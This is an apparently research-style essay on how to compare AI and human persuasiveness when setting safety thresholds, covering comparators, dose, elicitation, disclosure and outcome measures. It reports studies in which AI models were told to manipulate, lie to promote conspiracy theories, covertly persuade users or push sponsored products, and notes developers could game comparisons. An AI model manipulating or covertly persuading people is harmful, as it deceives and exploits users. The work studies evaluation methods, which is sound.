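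Given these results, a multiple of the human effect looks like a poor choice of threshold. The AI was 1.8 times as persuasive as the humans right after the conversation and almost five times as persuasive months later (1.9 points against 0.4), even though most of its influence had faded. The human effect may have been zero by then, so the true multiple is very uncertain. The difference in points, which fell from 5.6 to 1.5, describes the change better.

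### Which people are "human level"?

Suppose a regulator considers a model too persuasive if it beats humans by more than 5 points. In the 2026 study, the AI exceeds this margin against random laypeople, tournament winners and canvassers, but not against debaters, with or without coaching. The same models would therefore count as too persuasive or acceptable depending on whom the developer hired for the comparison. A developer that wanted to pass could recruit champion debaters and coach them, and the test would look rigorous.

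Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes between the median human, the median professional at their own job, and the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. The evidence that current AI surpasses the median person in a text conversation is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. The evidence for professionals is less direct, because typing to strangers is not what canvassers or debaters do best, and the canvassers did worse than the debaters. Nobody has tested the best humans. Hackenburg and colleagues name experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians as groups that might do better than the persuaders in their study, and note that people may listen differently to someone they already know and trust.

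A threshold therefore has to specify which people the model is compared with, how much they prepare and what medium they use. Well-prepared people typing to strangers are a sensible comparison for a model that will write to strangers online, but not for one that makes telephone calls. Speech takes away much of the model's advantage in speed, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. That may be partly why GPT-4o's voice mode did worse than humans in OpenAI's 2024 tests, though the model was also older.

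Comparisons of AI and human persuaders also need to specify the AI model. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) interprets the meta-analysis of seven studies as showing that AI had caught up with ordinary persuaders by 2025, and attributes AI's later wins to better models and live conversation. This explanation is plausible, and the experiment with the slowed-down AI supports the part about conversation. But the meta-analysis can't establish it with only 12 results and an overfitted statistical model. And Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already beating paid laypeople before researchers tested newer models.

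When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the pooled average initially favoured the humans, then moved towards zero and ended up slightly favouring the AI. An average over several years of models describes none of them well, and it is least informative about the newest model, which is the one a developer has to decide whether to release. The published version of the Hölbling paper appeared on 12 December 2025, when Hackenburg and colleagues had already been running their experiments for eight weeks.

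## Which differences in study design make a comparison invalid?

A developer that can't run a head-to-head trial has to compare its AI's effect with a human effect from another study, and the two studies will differ in design. Some differences hardly change the result, and analysts can correct for others. A few make the comparison invalid, even if both teams worked carefully.

### One AI, four effects

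Suppose a chatbot argues for a policy, and the people who talk to it then rate their agreement with the policy at 59 out of 100 on average. The researchers randomly assign other people from the same pool to four comparison groups. The figures in this example are invented, and the standardised effects assume a standard deviation of 30.

| What the comparison group got | Its average agreement | AI's effect, in points | AI's effect, standardised | What the effect measures |
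|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 46 | 13 | 0.43 | Everything that talking to the chatbot does |
| A neutral chat | 47 | 12 | 0.40 | What the chatbot's arguments do |
| A 200-word message | 53 | 6 | 0.20 | What the chatbot adds to something people could read |
| A chat with a human persuader | 55 | 4 | 0.13 | What the chatbot adds to a person's efforts |

The chatbot did the same thing in each comparison, but an evaluator with a threshold of 0.3 would call it too persuasive compared with no message or a neutral chat, and acceptable compared with a written message or a person.

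The size of a persuasion effect depends on the comparator. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 raised agreement by 6.9 points relative to the control group. A conversation with the same model raised it by another 3.6. The conversation's effect is therefore 10.5 points relative to no persuasion and 3.6 relative to the written message.

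An AI's effect looks smaller when the comparison group receives more persuasive material. Google DeepMind compared Gemini with flashcards full of arguments. An evaluator who compared those results with the average effect of a radio drama, whose comparison group received no such material, would underestimate Gemini's persuasiveness relative to the drama's.

The comparison can be corrected if two studies share a comparison group. If an AI beats a set of flashcards by 6 points, and the same flashcards beat a neutral chat by 6 points in another study, the AI should beat a neutral chat by about 12. This assumes that the flashcards work equally well in both studies, which is reasonable only if the participants are similar and the topic is the same. The uncertainty also grows, so if each effect has a margin of error of 3 points, the sum has a margin of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points.

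### Thirty seconds against six minutes

Studies also differ in dose, meaning how much persuasion each person receives. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the think tank AEI. That was roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

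If the chatbot's 3.9-point effect is four times that of an ad, an ad moves people by about one point. But if a typical ad lasts 30 seconds, the chatbot had twelve times as long. Twelve ads in a row would match the chatbot if each ad after the first added only about a quarter of a point. Later ads would almost certainly add less than a full point, because they would repeat much of what the earlier ones covered. Lin and colleagues showed that a long conversation moves people more than a short ad, but their comparison doesn't show whether a chatbot persuades more per minute.

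*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) came closer to giving the human and the AI equal time. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy*, the human persuader was a teacher who spent three minutes on video explaining a personal reason for supporting an immigration policy, while other participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

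In the immigration experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human on video. The researchers credit newer models, which are probably part of the explanation, but the video had also shrunk from three minutes to between 30 and 60 seconds. A speaker gets through perhaps 75 to 150 words in that time, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation. The shorter video can't explain everything, because the 2025 study also used a minimum-wage ad of that length.

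Even persuaders using the same chat window can write very different amounts of text. In an experiment on choices such as going vegan, GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two by a human persuader, according to the University of British Columbia's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025).

A calculated correction for dose can be too large. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. In the contest between AI and debaters, first released as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), limiting the AI to human speed and message length reduced its claims by about 25 per conversation. At 0.30 points each, its effect should have fallen by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2, so the correction would have been almost twice as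 large as it should be. Perhaps extra facts matter less once a conversation already contains a dozen, or perhaps the two studies counted claims differently.

A better remedy is to test the AI in the same format as the human persuaders. Most of the human averages come from one-way messages such as leaflets, films and ads. GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points with a written message, which is within the human range of roughly 3 to 9 points, and by 10.5 points in conversation, which is above it. An evaluator with only the conversation result couldn't tell whether the excess came from the AI or from the conversational format.

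There is some doubt about how much a conversation adds to persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But a study needs about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, assuming a standard deviation of 30 and no adjustment for earlier opinions. The larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues therefore deserve more weight.

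Judging whether an AI argues better than a person requires equal doses of each. A campaign manager choosing between a chatbot and an ad can compare them at unequal doses, because holding someone's attention for six minutes is part of what a chatbot offers. But the evaluator then also has to count everyone who would never start the conversation. Chen and colleagues therefore separate receiving a message from accepting it, and a survey that pays people to chat measures only acceptance.

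### How hard the evaluators try

A model's effect also depends on its instructions and training. Persuasion tests vary widely in how much elicitation they include, meaning work to get the best performance out of a model. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), chatbots with no elicitation simply discussed an issue and had no detectable effect on people's views. The estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect of interest to the researchers. When the researchers told the models to argue for a side, the models moved people towards it by a statistically significant amount.

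Hackenburg and colleagues tried much harder to make the model persuasive, comparing eight instructions, including a basic one that said only to be as persuasive as possible. The best instruction, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved people by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from the basic instruction. Moral reframing, which appeals to the other person's values, and deep canvassing, which explores their views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction, although both come from research on human persuaders.

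The team also tried post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text. In the version that worked best, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would persuade. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. The headline gain from post-training is "as much as 51%", but this method's average gain was smaller. It added 2.32 points for open models, from a base of 7.3 (a 32% gain), and 0.63 points for leading commercial models, from a base of 9.8 (6%). Even so, it made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

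The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, post-training and personal information had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all combinations. A developer who reported the average could describe AI as roughly level with the upper end of the human range, even though a determined propagandist might get 15.9 points from the same technology.

The best of many combinations may have scored highest by luck. To avoid this, Hackenburg and colleagues chose the combinations using one part of their data and measured the effect in another. Developers who report their model's highest score should do the same.

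An evaluator can't simply add 27% to a result from a basic instruction. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* used the same fact-heavy instruction on four newer models. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the AI's side.

| Model | Plain instruction | Fact-heavy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
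| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the fact-heavy one. The evidence that the fact-heavy instruction made OpenAI's models less persuasive is stronger than the evidence that it made the others more persuasive. In the study's first experiment, GPT-4.1 also fell from 17.1 to 12.7 with the fact-heavy instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 gained less than a point each. GPT-5 may have done better with the plain instruction because, when left to choose its own approach, it often urged people to take a concrete step such as calling their representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals, although the researchers did not assign the appeals at random.

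A test with default instructions understates how persuasive a model could be for a misuser who writes better ones, and nobody can work out from the test by how much. An evaluator can still trust a result above the threshold, since better instructions wouldn't make the model safe, but should be suspicious of a result below it, because better instructions might push the model over.

Safeguards can hide a model's ability almost completely. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI. When the researchers told models to promote the theory and allowed them to lie, belief in it rose substantially. Telling models to provide only accurate information greatly reduced this effect. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theory, so testing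 it on this task would mostly measure how often it refuses. A misuse threshold concerns what someone could achieve after getting around the refusal, so evaluators need to test a version of the model that complies.

(Permission to lie doesn't always help a persuader. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive on political issues. A likely reason for the difference is that most policies have some true facts in their favour, and most conspiracy theories have very few.)

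Human persuaders also do better with preparation, so a study should put similar effort into preparing both sides. An AI tuned over thousands of conversations will look impressive beside an average leaflet. A fairer comparison would use the best leaflet found in an equally long search.

### What people know about the persuader

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots in an eight-week field experiment. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question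 about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot's persuasive effect was twenty-one times smaller, but this difference can't be attributed to secrecy alone because the dose of persuasion also changed. The open conversation was devoted to persuasion, whereas the covert chatbot could begin persuading only after the user raised the topic, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. To separate the effects of secrecy and dose, researchers would need conversations that are just as focused on the policy but conceal the AI's purpose.

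Hidden persuasion can work well when the topic is sure to come up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. The chatbots' promotion of sponsored books had a large effect. The conversation was about choosing a book, so the chatbot always had an opportunity to promote one, and few people have firm opinions about books they haven't read.

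Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason not to treat the 21-point figure as a forecast for the general public. The figure still describes what can happen once someone agrees to talk. Most experiments with human persuaders also measure persuasion under that condition.

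People may know that someone is trying to persuade them without knowing whether it is a person or an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, using "but" and "however" less often, and were persuaded more.

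Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with an AI because they regard its position as fixed. Arguing back would help protect them from being persuaded, because it makes people think of reasons for their own view. In further experiments that support this explanation, the AI's advantage shrank when researchers told people that it could change its mind or asked them to persuade it, and disappeared when people read a message they couldn't answer. Stanford GSB does report that people are more receptive to an opposing written message when they think an AI wrote it, but people can be receptive to a message without being persuaded by it.

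Disclosure can make an AI more or less persuasive, depending on what is revealed. Telling people that their partner is a machine can make it more persuasive, but *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that perceived bias made ChatGPT less persuasive in three-round conversations about economic misconceptions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that preparing people beforehand also makes them harder to persuade.

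The experiments on which evaluators rely differ in whether participants know they are talking to an AI. According to Nature Asia (2025), the voters in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In the contest with debaters, nobody was told whether their partner was human. Withholding this information is better for comparing what the two sides wrote. It is also better for estimating misuse, because a fraudster's chatbot would usually pose as a person. If a developer tells all participants that they are talking to an AI, Tomaino's result suggests that the test will overstate how well the chatbot would do in disguise. The developer can measure the difference by telling only half of the participants, chosen at random.

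### Which side the AI takes

Some researchers give the AI a fixed position, so it often argues for a view the participant already holds. Others always have it argue against the participant's view. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* switched from the first approach to the second between its two experiments.

Participants' initial views can change the measured effect a great deal. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 points for everyone and 15.2 for people who initially disagreed. Someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale has almost no room to move up. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI could lower people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no sign that they could raise it. If both of the studies being compared recorded people's initial answers, an analyst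 can correct for this difference by comparing only people who started on the same side.

A study with tailored arguments is still comparable to one without them, because no method of tailoring that Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than a point. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after the researchers had assigned them to a group. This didn't matter either, because the main results held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

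In the table below, a difference is correctable if a calculation with the existing results can repair the comparison, fatal if only a new test can, and harmless if the evaluator can ignore the difference.

| Difference between the studies | What it does to the AI's apparent effect | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparators differ, with no group in common | Shrinks it if the AI's comparison group also received persuasion | Fatal | Add the human study's comparison group to the AI test |
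| Short human message, long AI conversation | Raises it | Fatal for judging who argues better | Test the AI in the human format |
| Default instructions, result below the threshold | Usually lowers it, by an unknown amount | Fatal | Try several instructions and remove safeguards |
| Covert, occasional persuasion in one study, an open conversation in the other | Much lower for covert persuasion | Fatal | Equalise the time spent on the topic |
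| Only the AI study tells people that their partner is an AI | Raises it in conversations | Fatal if the gap is small | Tell a random half |
| Comparators differ, with a group in common | Shrinks it, as above | Correctable | Add the effects |
| AI argues only with opponents | Raises it | Correctable | Compare people who started on the same side |
| Default instructions, result above the threshold | Usually lowers it | Harmless | None needed |
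| No message in one study, a neutral chat in the other | Little change | Usually harmless | None needed |
| Tailored arguments in one study only | Adds up to a point | Harmless unless the result is very close | None needed |
| A few per cent of participants drop out | Little change | Harmless if the groups lose similar numbers | Check the results with the missing people included |

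## When do different outcome measures make a comparison invalid?

An evaluator can't compare the sizes of two effects if one experiment measured what people thought and the other measured what they did, even if both used the same comparator, equally long conversations and equally well-prepared persuaders. Comparing rankings of messages is safer, because the message that changes opinions more usually changes behaviour more too, but a recent AI study found an important exception.

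### From a rating to a costly act

Persuasion researchers measure five main kinds of outcome, listed here from the furthest from real harm to the closest:

1. how persuasive people say a message is, as in OpenAI's Reddit test
2. their attitude, meaning what they themselves think about the subject
3. their intention, meaning what they say they will do
4. a small real act, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus
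5. a costly or lasting act, such as handing over savings or refusing a vaccine

People who worry about misuse are mostly concerned with the last kind, which evaluators can rarely measure. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. Evaluators therefore have to measure something milder and assume it is linked to the harm.

### Ratings of persuasiveness

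The weakest relationship is between how persuasive people say a message is and whether it persuades them. Health campaigners often use such ratings to choose between drafts because they are quick to collect and don't require a control group. They are usually called perceived message effectiveness, which *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* defines as the target audience's ratings of a message's likely persuasive impact.

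The main argument for these ratings is that they correlate with attitudes. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found an average correlation of .41, after correcting for measurement error. This correlation is across people, but a campaigner or evaluator wants to compare messages. In the following invented example, three people read leaflet A and three others read leaflet B.

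| | Rating of the leaflet, out of 10 | Agreement afterwards, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 5, 7, 9 (average 7) | 40, 60, 80 (average 60) |
| Leaflet B | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) | 44, 64, 84 (average 64) |

Across the six people, the correlation between rating and agreement is .91, even though leaflet A has the higher rating and leaflet B's readers agree more. One possible reason is that people who already like a cause tend to praise any message that supports it, which produces a correlation regardless of how well the message works.

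In practice too, the message people rate higher is often the less effective one. In O'Keefe's 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of cases, not significantly better than chance. In *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs*, researchers showed 569 young adults in Vermont either eight messages against vaping or eight about sun safety. Those who saw the vaping messages responded well to them, but the researchers found no effect on beliefs about vaping, perceived harm or behaviour in the sample as a whole.

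Some evidence also supports using ratings of persuasiveness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which uses such ratings, cites a randomised study in which anti-vaping ads that people rated as more persuasive made them less susceptible, much later, to vaping. Ratings may work for some kinds of message, but this is too little evidence to support a safety threshold.

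Evaluators still use ratings to measure AI persuasiveness. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), online workers judged which of two speakers was more persuasive. Their agreement was only 0.188, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers say that persuasiveness is subjective and that the overall rankings were stable anyway. Stable rankings show that people consistently rate some speakers as more persuasive, but not that those speakers change anyone's mind.

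### Google DeepMind's study of beliefs and acts

Akbulut and colleagues measured both beliefs and actions in nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. They divided participants about equally among the AI instructed to manipulate, the AI without that instruction, and the slanted information cards.

The experiments covered three subjects. In public policy, participants rated their support for a proposal. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower, gentler one.

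The researchers turned people's answers on a 0–100 scale into two yes-or-no outcomes. Participants who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards flipped their belief if they crossed the midpoint of 50. Participants who started on the same side, or exactly at 50, strengthened their belief if they covered at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60 had to reach 80, but someone who started at 90 only had to reach 95.

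Each participant then made two decisions, one free and one involving money. In the first, they could sign a petition anonymously in the policy experiments, or ask to consult an adviser in the other two. In the second, they could donate part of a bonus worth about $3 to a non-profit, stake an extra bonus on the investments they had just chosen, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants didn't know that when they decided.

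The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, first after the cards and then after talking with the AI told to manipulate. The percentages come from the study's counts, and the odds ratios are in brackets.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 47 → 56 (1.46) | 17 → 49 (4.76) | 58 → 59 (1.04) |
| Flipped belief | 31 → 49 (2.10) | 35 → 65 (3.44) | 46 → 55 (1.42) |
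| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 34 → 40 (1.34) | 17 → 20 (1.20) | 20 → 21 (1.07) |
| Committed money | 12 → 15 (1.25) | 52 → 62 (1.52) | 10 → 11 (1.16) |

The AI usually changed beliefs more than actions. In public policy, it won over 18 more opponents per hundred than the cards did, but persuaded only about three more people per hundred to donate, a difference that could be due to chance. In health, it won over more people than the cards did but had no detectable effect on either action.

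The cost of an act does not fully explain the pattern. In finance, the AI clearly increased the share of people who staked money, but not the share who asked for free advice. Perhaps a conversation about which fund will grow leads naturally to staking a bonus but leaves people seeing little need for an adviser.

The petition test's design also partly guaranteed a link between belief and action. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, and the researchers counted only signatures on petitions that matched the AI's goal. A signature could therefore count only if the participant ended up agreeing with the AI.

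*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the study, concludes that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another. The odds ratios for strengthened beliefs range from 1.04 in health to 4.76 in finance, but much of that gap comes from the cards. Only 17% of people strengthened their belief after the finance cards, compared with 58% after the health cards, which took the form of reviews from a focus group. After talking with the AI, 49% did in finance and 59% in health. By this measure, the AI did best in finance only because the cards did so badly there. For flipped beliefs, by contrast, finance did have the highest percentage after the AI conversation.

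Manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success. The researchers counted them only in the policy conversations, where the version told to manipulate used them over three times as often but changed about as many minds. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the AI may have used guilt and fear when someone was already resisting.

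The instruction to manipulate did sometimes help in the other domains. In health, 55% of opponents flipped with it and 41% without it. Counting tactics is also difficult. The researchers used an AI model, which was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set with many borderline cases.

### Why a converted odds ratio is still not an attitude effect

The odds ratio of 2.10 for flipped beliefs about policy converts to a *d* of 0.41, by the same formula that gave 0.71 for Gemini's earlier safety test. That is close to both the chatbot's effect (0.40) and the human reference (0.43) in the running example, and larger than the average effect of dramas on attitudes (0.28). These comparisons don't justify concluding that Gemini is about as persuasive as people, or somewhat more so.

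Whether someone flips depends on where they start as well as how far they move. Suppose an AI moves every opponent by 12 points. They all cross the midpoint if they start at 40, but none do if they start at 20. A study of average attitudes would report 12 points either way. The conversion can't correct for this because it assumes a roughly bell-shaped spread of opinion. Everyone who could flip started on one side of the midpoint, so their final answers probably don't have that shape.

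The 0.41 figure was also measured only among opponents, whereas most of the human averages include people who agreed from the start. It measures the effect relative to a set of slanted cards.

The effect size also depends on which policy outcome is measured. The same formula gives 0.21 for strengthened beliefs, 0.16 for petitions and 0.12 for donations. If a developer set a threshold of 0.2, the same AI would exceed it on both belief outcomes but stay below it on petitions and donations. To find out whether Gemini flips more people than a human would, researchers would have to put human persuaders in the same chat and count how many people they flip.

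### When opinions and petitions disagree

Attitudes are easy to measure, but an evaluator can discount a change in attitudes to estimate a change in behaviour only if the AI that changes attitudes most also changes behaviour most. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

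Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The paper also reviews other randomised experiments on petition signing. The AI's effects were comparable to those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing, and often larger. These experiments are a better human baseline for petitions than an average of attitude effects because they measure the same outcome, although they differ considerably from one another.

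The researchers then compared the versions of the AI. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

These correlations are imprecise. With only 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the interval for the eight strategies is even wider. Each combination in the first experiment also had only about 430 participants, so chance alone could shift its measured effect on signing by a couple of percentage points. If the true effects on signing were all similar, this noise would hide a real correlation.

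The results for instructions are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was again among the best at changing attitudes but was the worst of the eight at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. The best at getting signatures was a combined strategy that let the AI choose from all the others, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people make a concrete plan to act, at 21.2.

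The AI also changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing someone's mind, from mobilisation, getting people who already agree to act. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025) suggests one reason for the difference: people whose views conflict with a message may argue against it and resent the attempt to persuade them. An appeal to sign now may only annoy opponents, but remind supporters of something they already meant to do.

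In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to rely on information. An evaluator who used the same instruction to test whether an AI can get people to act would probably underestimate the AI's ability to do so. The petition experiments are also limited, as the researchers acknowledge, because signing takes very little effort and nobody knows whether the effect would extend to decisions such as whether to get vaccinated.

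### Why rankings can carry over when sizes don't

Research on human persuasion, however, mostly suggests that comparisons between messages remain valid across different outcome measures. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe (2021) examined 317 studies of 22 choices in message design. The relative persuasiveness of two messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. O'Keefe had reached a similar conclusion from other meta-analyses in 2013. Campaigners who can't observe behaviour can therefore ask about intentions and still usually choose the better message.

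Messages can rank the same way on two outcomes even though their effect sizes differ, because some acts are harder than others. Suppose people's willingness to help a cause follows a bell curve, and they act once it passes a certain level, which is higher for harder acts. Without persuasion, 34% would sign a petition and 12% would donate. A message that raises everyone's willingness by 0.2 standard deviations increases these figures to about 42% and 16%. A message half as strong increases them to about 38% and 14%. The stronger message has the larger effect on both outcomes, but it adds about eight percentage points to signing and only four to donating.

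This reasoning assumes that both messages raise the same kind of willingness, which probably wasn't true in the petition experiments. Facts made more people approve of the cause, while plans and commitments got people who already approved to act, so the strategies could rank differently on the two outcomes.

The attitude that researchers choose to measure may also matter. Someone can strongly support disarmament without having any view on whether to sign a petition today. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviewed meta-analyses from many fields and ranked ways of changing individuals' behaviour. Interventions aimed at knowledge had the least impact, and those aimed at general skills and general attitudes had the next least. This fits the petition results, in which the AI taught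 people about an issue and improved their opinion of the cause but didn't get more signatures than other approaches. The petition researchers measured general support, not intentions, so their results don't contradict O'Keefe's finding that intentions predict behaviour well.

At least one result suggests that the ranking of AI and human persuaders carries over from one outcome measure to another. In the 2026 contest, the AI beat professional canvassers both at changing policy attitudes and at raising donations. Its relative lead was much larger for donations, although it also had different instructions for the two tasks.

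An attitude test can therefore provide some evidence that one persuader is better than another at getting people to act, but it can't show that an AI exceeds the human effect on behaviour by a set margin, which a threshold requires.

### When researchers ask

An answer one minute after a conversation and an answer four months later are different outcomes, even if the question and the scale are the same. Comparing the chatbot's immediate effect of 0.40 with the effect of 0.08 that canvassers still had on attitudes to immigrants after four months would make the chatbot look five times as persuasive. But the AI in the contest with debaters had an effect of only about 0.06 at the follow-up months later, so most of the apparent advantage came from measuring sooner.

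Persuasive effects fade at different rates, so no standard discount can correct for a difference in when they were measured. An evaluator with only immediate results for an AI should compare them with immediate human results.

A persuasive effect can fade after people have already acted on it. The AI's effect on generosity wore off within months, but Save the Children still had the first donations. To judge whether an AI could help a fraudster, an evaluator should therefore measure what people do straight after the conversation. For an election, the relevant outcome is how they vote, which may be weeks later.

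## How far does an effect depend on who is being persuaded?

The size of a persuasive effect depends on who took part in the experiment, but for broad groups of adults in one country it usually depends more on the experiment's design. The two important exceptions are that people's starting opinions can greatly change the result, and that an average can hide a small group whom an AI persuades very easily.

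### Students, paid volunteers and voters

Much of the older research on human persuasion used students because they were cheap to recruit and close at hand. In 1999, students made up 86% of the samples in one leading journal of social psychology and 63% in another, according to *How Random is That?*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science. Most AI studies instead recruit adults who take online surveys for money. In the contest between AI and debaters, the people being persuaded were volunteers from Prolific, paid about £12 an hour. Canvassers in field trials talk to voters who happen to be at home.

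Students may be easier to persuade than other adults. The psychologist David Sears argued in 1986 that they are likely to have less settled attitudes and to comply more readily with authority. If so, human averages based on students are too high a baseline for the general public, and an AI tested on the public will look less persuasive than it is. (Sears also thought students had stronger cognitive skills, which might protect them from bad arguments.)

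Evidence is mixed on how far an effect depends on who is being persuaded. In 2001, Robert Peterson compared students with other people on 65 relationships from psychological and behavioural research. APS reports that nearly one in five relationships differed in direction between the groups, and that in 29% one group's effect was at least twice the other's. But a ratio can make a small difference look large. Effects of 0.05 and 0.10 standard deviations differ by a factor of two, but on a scale with a standard deviation of 30 they are 1.5 points apart. An effect near zero can also change direction by chance.

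*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies of messages that try to make people feel guilty. The average effect was about the same for students (0.19), online panels (0.19) and community samples (0.20). When the analysis adjusted for features such as each study's year and country, the effect was 0.30 larger for students than for online panels. This is weak evidence that students are easier to persuade, because the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.57 and the model adjusts for several features at once with only 26 studies.

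*In Defense of External Validity* (Snook, 2011) found a few small differences between students and other adults, but never in the effect under study. For example, students might support a policy more than other adults do, while a message moves both groups by the same amount. An evaluator who compares effects needs only the size of the shift to be equal. *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics* (2019) tested seven well-known effects, two of them on opinion change, and found that results from undergraduates generalised to representative samples of American adults. However, an effect that appears in both groups can still be larger in one.

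### Do results from online volunteers hold for everyone else?

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, reanalysed 27 survey experiments that researchers had run on both a nationally representative sample of Americans and volunteers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The average effects were similar in the two samples. Coppock and his colleagues also compared 393 pairs of subgroup effects, such as the effect on women in each sample. The effects differed significantly in 15% of the pairs, three times the share expected by chance, so some differences were real. But no pair had significant effects in opposite directions.

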